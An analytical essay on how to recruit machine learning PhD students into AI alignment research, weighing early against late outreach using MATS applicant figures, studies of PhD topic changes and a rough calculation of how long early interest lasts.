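For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list later did alignment work, a comparison of the two groups would detect the difference about four times in five. If the rates were 80% and 70%, it would detect the difference only about one time in three, so several programmes would need to pool their data to detect a modest effect reliably.

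Even in this comparison, people with offers are probably somewhat stronger on average than those on the list, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. Some rejected applicants might also decide they aren't good enough and give up on the field, so part of the gap would be harm done by the rejection. Others get into another programme or try again, which would narrow the gap. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before.

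Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised a different objection. In their view, a few outstanding participants often achieve more than all the others combined, and you can't learn anything about those few by comparing the fifteenth-best applicant with the sixteenth. Thomas-Walters, replying to another commenter who had made a similar point, argued that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to get into the field without help. Nobody in the discussion offered data on this.

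A lottery among good applicants would give clearer results, but Kidd opposes it because MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose whom they work with, and because he thinks the field has too little time before human-level AI to give places to weaker candidates. These objections don't apply to looking up what past applicants are doing now. ML4Good has said it will aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

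### When the interest began

Little evidence shows when alignment researchers first became interested in the field. Programmes record the stage of education people had reached when they applied or answered a survey. In the 2024 MATS survey, 40% of alumni had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then fell to 8% in summer 2026. The fall may not be real, because the 2026 education levels add up to only 75% of applicants.

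Academic backgrounds vary. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the alignment organisation Apollo Research, did a PhD in machine learning, while MATS describes Cody Rushing, who works with Redwood Research on keeping AI systems under control, as still an undergraduate. MATS chose them to advertise the programme, so they may not be typical.

The career stage at which people join a programme is also a poor guide to when they became interested. Most of the people who entered AI safety after BlueDot's 2022 course had wanted to enter the field before the course started, and about a quarter of the latest MATS applicants had applied at least once before. A student who joins a programme in the fourth year of her PhD may have wanted to do alignment research since she was an undergraduate. Records of when people joined would then make their preferences appear to have formed later than they did.

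## Whether to recruit early, late or by changing the jobs

An organisation that wants more machine learning PhD students to do alignment research can approach them in their first years or wait until they have nearly finished. It can also spend its money on better jobs instead of trying to change students' preferences. Nobody appears to have compared these options directly.

Early outreach is appealing because a first-year student has made few decisions that are hard to undo. She may have no thesis topic or supervisor, so one good course could affect several years of research. A fourth-year student who wanted to switch to alignment would have to drop half-finished papers and perhaps find a new supervisor. Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021) makes the most open published case for reaching students before then. Effective Thesis advises students on research topics. It describes its work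 as "steering students who will become researchers" towards problems, including AI safety, that matter to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Its web page *Our advice for an impactful research career* says more mildly that a thesis could affect what students work on for the rest of their careers. The careers advisers 80,000 Hours write in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that university groups "can drastically increase" the number of students who enter the field, but can easily collapse without strong organisers. Neither organisation focuses only on PhD students, who made up 23% of everyone who had applied to Effective Thesis by 2021.

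Nobody seems to have published a full case for recruiting late, but one is easy to build. By her fourth year, a student knows whether she prefers running experiments or proving theorems, and has some idea of how good she is at each. An alignment team can read her papers before hiring her, and she can judge its offer against what she has learned about herself. *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career* warns that students who choose a direction at the start of the PhD, when they know little about their options, may become locked in. *ML safety research advice*, an online guide, recommends starting graduate school only with "a solid idea of what research you'll work on", a good career reason and a compatible supervisor. This supports knowing your tastes before you commit, but it fits poorly with recruiting late in the PhD, because students who followed it would have chosen their research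 before they enrolled.

One reason to change the jobs is that many people already seem to want them. MATS made offers to about one in twenty applicants for summer 2026. If many of the others were good enough, the field is short of places more than interested people, and persuading more first-year students to apply would only add to the number turned away. Employers could also design jobs around what students already like. Many students in the US panel who lost interest in academia still cared about basic research and research freedom. An alignment institute that offered both, without the grant applications, might suit them.

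It might not have to match company pay either. The median student in Sauermann and Roach's 2014 survey wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing. If a company offered such a student $170,000 to do secret research, she should accept about $144,000 for the same job with permission to publish. The survey covered science and engineering in general, so the $26,000 saving is only a rough guide.

### What early outreach depends on

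The case for early outreach needs four claims to be true:

1. Students' preferences are still unsettled in the first years of the PhD.
2. Recruiters can influence those preferences.
3. Findings about how students choose between academia and industry also apply to how they choose a research topic.
4. A student who becomes interested early is still interested when she chooses a job.

Plenty of evidence shows that preferences are unsettled early on, but they are often unsettled later too. Some of the biomedical students Wood and colleagues interviewed graduated without a settled plan. In *The unhappy postdoc* (Grinstein and Treister, 2017), 71.3% of postdocs recalled starting their fellowship with the goal of a tenure-track post, and 50% still had that goal when surveyed. The share aiming for research in a company had risen from 12% to 26%. These are goals rather than preferences, so job prospects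 probably explain part of the shift. Still, if people are changing their minds years after the PhD, employers have less reason to recruit early.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest an argument for recruiting early. One reason placement figures did not change chemistry students' careers may be that the students' preferences were already strong by then. Even if preferences never fully settle, early outreach could be worthwhile if the difficulty of changing course is the real obstacle.

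It is less clear that recruiters can influence what students want. The best evidence comes from outside the alignment field, such as the experiment in which telling students that professors supported teaching careers made them rate teaching higher. Alignment programmes have mostly attracted people who were already interested, as the previous section described.

Effective Thesis has the same difficulty. It sent a feedback form to about 104 students who had finished their theses, and 44 replied. About a third of them said its main value to them was influencing their choice of topic, and more than half of that third, perhaps eight to ten people, thought they would probably not have changed direction without it. Effective Thesis assumes that happier students were more likely to reply.

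Effective Thesis's 36 best cases include no one known to have been new to effective altruism when they applied. Among applicants who had never heard of the movement, 47% dropped out before their first call with an adviser, compared with 26% of all applicants. Effective Thesis concludes that it works best with students who already have some interest. Its record suggests that early outreach does more to help interested students act than to create interest. But that record is a poor guide to alignment, because only one of the 36 cases came under a heading that mentioned AI safety (about five more concerned AI governance).

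### Choosing a topic and choosing a sector

The case for early outreach is weakest where it uses evidence about students' preferred sector to draw conclusions about their preferred research topic. Nearly all the evidence on how preferences change during the PhD concerns academia and industry, and alignment researchers work in both.

Suppose two PhD students, Lena and Sam, both start out hoping to become professors who study deception in language models. Lena comes to hate grant applications and joins a company's alignment team. Sam still wants to be a professor but now prefers to work on image generation. Roach and Sauermann's panel would record that Lena lost interest in an academic career and Sam didn't. But someone recruiting alignment researchers would count Lena as the success, because she still works on alignment.

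Students who lose interest in academia may also lose interest in alignment, depending on the reason. A student put off by grant applications or by running a laboratory has no reason to like alignment less. One who is tired of research altogether, as some in the panel seem to have been, will probably lose interest in alignment too. A student who no longer enjoys theory might even come to like alignment more if she encounters it as practical work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour.

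Students could also lose interest in a topic more easily than in a sector. A new technique can make a machine learning topic look dated within two years, while a professor's job changes slowly. But a student's thesis, co-authors and skills tie her to her topic. These considerations conflict, so it is better to look at when students choose topics and how often they change them.

### When PhD topics become fixed

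Many students narrow their options very early. *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group* (Verostek, Miller and Zwickl, 2024) draws on interviews with 40 first- and second-year physics students at 13 institutions. Eight had committed to a research group before the PhD began, ten more did so in the first semester, and another 16 joined one by the end of the summer after the first year. This timing roughly matched department handbooks, which generally treated the end of the first year or the start of the second as the normal time to find a supervisor.

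Of these 40 students, 24 described themselves at some point as open to studying a range of areas. Students who had done research as undergraduates often narrowed their interests before they arrived, and Verostek and colleagues cite earlier work showing that students tend to limit their options to topics they already know. If machine learning students behave similarly, a recruiter who first meets them in their second year will find most of them already in a research group. The best time to recruit them might be the months before the PhD, when they are deciding where to apply and whom to work with.

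Joining a group doesn't completely fix a student's topic. A group that studies language models might let a student work on alignment, while one that studies protein folding probably wouldn't. Of the 22 students who joined their current group in the second semester or later, or were still looking, 7 had already left another group. The sample was small, and physics and computer science departments may match students with supervisors differently.

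Later changes seem to be less common. Van de Schoot, Yerkes and colleagues (2013), in *What Took Them So Long?*, surveyed people who completed a PhD at one of four Dutch universities in 2008–2009. Of those whose timelines they analysed, 28.5% of women and 23.1% of men had changed their supervisor, institute or thesis topic. The survey combined these three changes, so at most about a quarter had changed topic. But the survey excluded anyone who had quit, and Dutch PhD projects mostly follow a plan set in advance, which leaves less room for changes. Students' work may also shift considerably within a topic without them considering it a change.

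People change direction much more freely before the PhD. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 PhD applications to a large public research university and found that 38.5% were for a programme outside the field of the applicant's previous degree. The average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Among those who enrolled, people who had changed field graduated more slowly; their rate of graduating at any given time was about 11% lower. They published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

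Moving from one part of machine learning to alignment is a smaller step than most of these changes of field, so the admission penalty may be even smaller. Xiang and colleagues also estimate that a reference from someone who publishes in the new field removes about three-quarters of the penalty, although on their main measure this result could be due to chance. A short research project with an alignment mentor before the PhD might provide such a reference.

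People can also change topic after the PhD. *Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (Duan, Memon and colleagues, 2024) tracked 45,572 people who had done a postdoc. Among those who became faculty, people who had moderately changed topic between the PhD and the postdoc wrote more, or more highly cited, papers early in the job. *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* (Youyou and Feng, 2025), a commentary on the study, puts their advantage over people who did not change at about half a standard deviation. This shows that changing topic need not ruin a career, but not that it improves one, since abler researchers may find it easier to change. The study also divided all of research into only 19 disciplines, so it would not have counted a move from image recognition to alignment as a change.

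Established researchers tend to add topics rather than replace them. According to *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), about two-thirds of US faculty take up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, while nearly all continue with at least one old one. A recruiter might therefore persuade a professor to start an alignment project without giving up her other work. But this could be expensive. The economist Kyle Myers found that it takes a lot of grant money to get scientists to change direction, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

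Switching topics may also hurt the researchers themselves. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that scientists who often switched topics in the first 12 years of their careers published less overall, though some may have switched because their projects were failing.

Effective Thesis claims that researchers rarely move far from their first topic, citing a 2017 study by Jia, Wang and Szymanski. That study is weak evidence about theses because few people who left research after the PhD, or joined a company that published little, would have been included. According to Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science*, it covered 14,715 scientists who had each published more than 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society.

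Employers influence researchers' topics too. *Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection* (2024) compares early-career faculty who accepted a department's job offer with others who turned one down. The two groups differed significantly in how many people moved closer to the department's research topics, even excluding papers co-written with its members. A good machine learning researcher with no particular interest in alignment might therefore develop one after joining an alignment organisation. Similarly, a student who became interested in alignment in her first year could lose that interest in a job where nobody shares it.

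Research topics seem to settle earlier than preferences between sectors, and then to become easier to change again whenever someone changes jobs. Early outreach is therefore better for influencing what students research during the PhD than what they do for the rest of their careers.

### How many students early outreach must win

No published study has followed students from an alignment recruiter's first contact early in the PhD to their first job. Effective Thesis tried something similar with students at all levels. It sent a long-term survey to about 100 people a year after they were due to finish and received 15 replies. Four of the 12 who answered the relevant question gave Effective Thesis more than half the credit for a change in their career path. Fifteen replies are too few to show how long an early interest usually lasts.

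A rough calculation can still show what early outreach would have to achieve. It rests on three assumptions:

- Early outreach reaches students in the first or second year, and late outreach reaches the same group three years later.
- An early interest in alignment lasts as well as an early interest in academia did in the US panel, where 55 of every 80 interested students stayed interested.
- Everyone won over late is still interested when choosing a job soon afterwards.

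Of 100 students persuaded early, 69 would then still be interested at the end. Early outreach would therefore have to persuade about 1.45 times as many students as late outreach to end with the same number of interested students. If late outreach persuaded 2% of the students it approached, early outreach would need to persuade 2.9%.

The best choice depends heavily on how long students' interest lasts. The last row of the table is an invented case in which interest a recruiter has just created is more easily lost than interest students already had.

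| Basis for the estimate | Still interested three years later | Early wins needed for every 100 late wins |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists in the panel (65 of every 80) | 81% | 123 |
| Whole panel, after subtracting students who gained interest | 75% | 133 |
| Whole panel | 69% | 145 |
| Invented case | 50% | 200 |

Early outreach may well win 1.45 times as many students, since first-years have less to give up, but nobody has measured this.

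The calculation so far leaves out alignment research that students do during the PhD. Suppose early and late outreach each win 100 students. If those won early start alignment research immediately, the 69 who stay interested each do three years of it before late outreach begins. If the other 31 lose interest halfway through on average, they each do a year and a half. The total is about 253 years of research. Late outreach ends with 31 more people in the field, and each of them would have to work for about eight years to match that total.

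That probably overstates the value of early outreach. If a student's year of research is worth half as much as a qualified researcher's, the extra people would catch up in four years. If, in addition, only half of the students recruited early can find a supervisor who lets them work on alignment, the extra people would catch up in two years.

A recruiter with money to spend this year is instead choosing between today's new students and those who have nearly finished. Someone who thinks AI will soon be as capable as people may care mainly about the next three years. Over those years, 100 new students would again do about 253 years of research. If 100 students near the end of the PhD spent one year finishing their theses and then two years in alignment jobs, they would do 200 years, but as qualified researchers. New students would be the better choice only if a year of a student's research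 were worth more than about four-fifths of a qualified researcher's. It therefore often makes more sense for a recruiter in a hurry to approach students who are about to finish.

### What each explanation would recommend

What recruiters should do also depends on why students' preferences change. If students mostly arrive with settled tastes and choose jobs that suit them, recruiters should find the ones who would like alignment research and tell them about it. They could then compete on pay and research freedom. Trying to change the minds of students who dislike the work would waste money at any stage.

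If the PhD changes what students want, recruiters should let them try alignment research. Effective Thesis' *Navigating Your Undergrad or Masters Topic Choice* recommends treating a thesis as an experiment to find out how much you enjoy research and how good you are at it. One early project would not be enough, because a student who disliked alignment in her first year might like it in her fourth. Early projects also attract machine learning students who want any research experience they can get, and a recruiter can't easily tell them apart from students who care about alignment. A second project, later in the PhD, would help with both problems.

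If students adjust to their job prospects, recruiters should publish how many alignment jobs exist, what they pay and how many applicants get one. This would discourage some students. Judging by the chemistry experiment, the figures alone are unlikely to change many careers, but they are easy to provide and students deserve to know their chances of getting a job.

If supervisors matter most, recruiters should fund professors before students choose their groups, and should find out how those professors treat their students. Verostek and colleagues identified two kinds of physics student who were at higher risk of leaving the PhD: those with broad interests who struggled to find a group, and those who joined a group early because of the research and then had a bad relationship with the supervisor. A recruiter who hurries first-years towards the few professors working on alignment could produce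 more of the second kind. As a simple precaution, the recruiter could ask students to talk to a group's current members before joining.

More freedom and better pay would help under almost any of these explanations, so an employer can offer them without knowing which is right. But they won't attract students who have never heard of alignment research, so changing the jobs can't entirely replace outreach.

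### Which employers to recruit for

Recruiters who agree that students should work on alignment may still disagree about where. In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed safety-minded staff at the leading AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that their safety work is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. Bengio has a stake in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI intended to be safe by design, and says it needs more people.

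Some have already made such a move. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a decision to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

The dispute affects what counts as successful recruitment, though neither of them was writing to PhD students. A recruiter who agrees with Bengio would no longer count Lena, who left academia for a company's alignment team, as a success. That recruiter needs students to stay interested in alignment and also to turn down some of the best-paid jobs in the field, so the evidence on how students choose between sectors matters after all. The 1.45 would stay the same if students recruited early and late were equally likely to join these companies. Better jobs at universities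 and non-profits would become more important, because these employers would have to make up for lower pay with things like research freedom.

### Steering students before they know their own minds

Early outreach is most effective when students are least sure what they want and least able to judge whether a recruiter's advice suits them. If a first-year student chooses alignment and later finds that she would have preferred robotics, the recruiter still gets several years of alignment research, but she is left with a thesis and contacts in a field she doesn't enjoy. Effective Thesis' *Choosing a research direction to suit you* warns PhD students that they could get locked in to a field that isn't especially high impact, and a student can get locked in to alignment in the same way.

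Students may also not realise why someone is advising them. Effective Thesis avoids effective altruism labels at first and introduces the community later, as an option. Its stated reasons are mainly to protect the movement, which low-quality work under its name could discredit. It publishes its aims, but a student who hasn't read them could think they were getting neutral help with choosing a topic, when their advisers have strong views about which problems matter.

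The best reply is that nobody chooses a topic free of influence. Supervisors steer students towards whatever their grants pay for, and companies attract them with internships and salaries. If alignment organisations waited until the fourth year, students would hear from everyone else first and be no freer. A student who has tried alignment research for a summer also knows more about her own tastes than one who has only read about it.

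This reply works well for courses and short projects, which students can easily leave, but less well for funding that a student would lose if she changed her mind. Recruiters could answer much of the objection by telling students what they, as recruiters, hope to achieve and what might put students off, including the short-term grants that some alignment researchers live on and the dispute over whether to work for the leading companies. A funder that pays for a whole PhD could also let students keep their stipend for a year after changing topic. If few students wanted to change, this would cost the funder very little.
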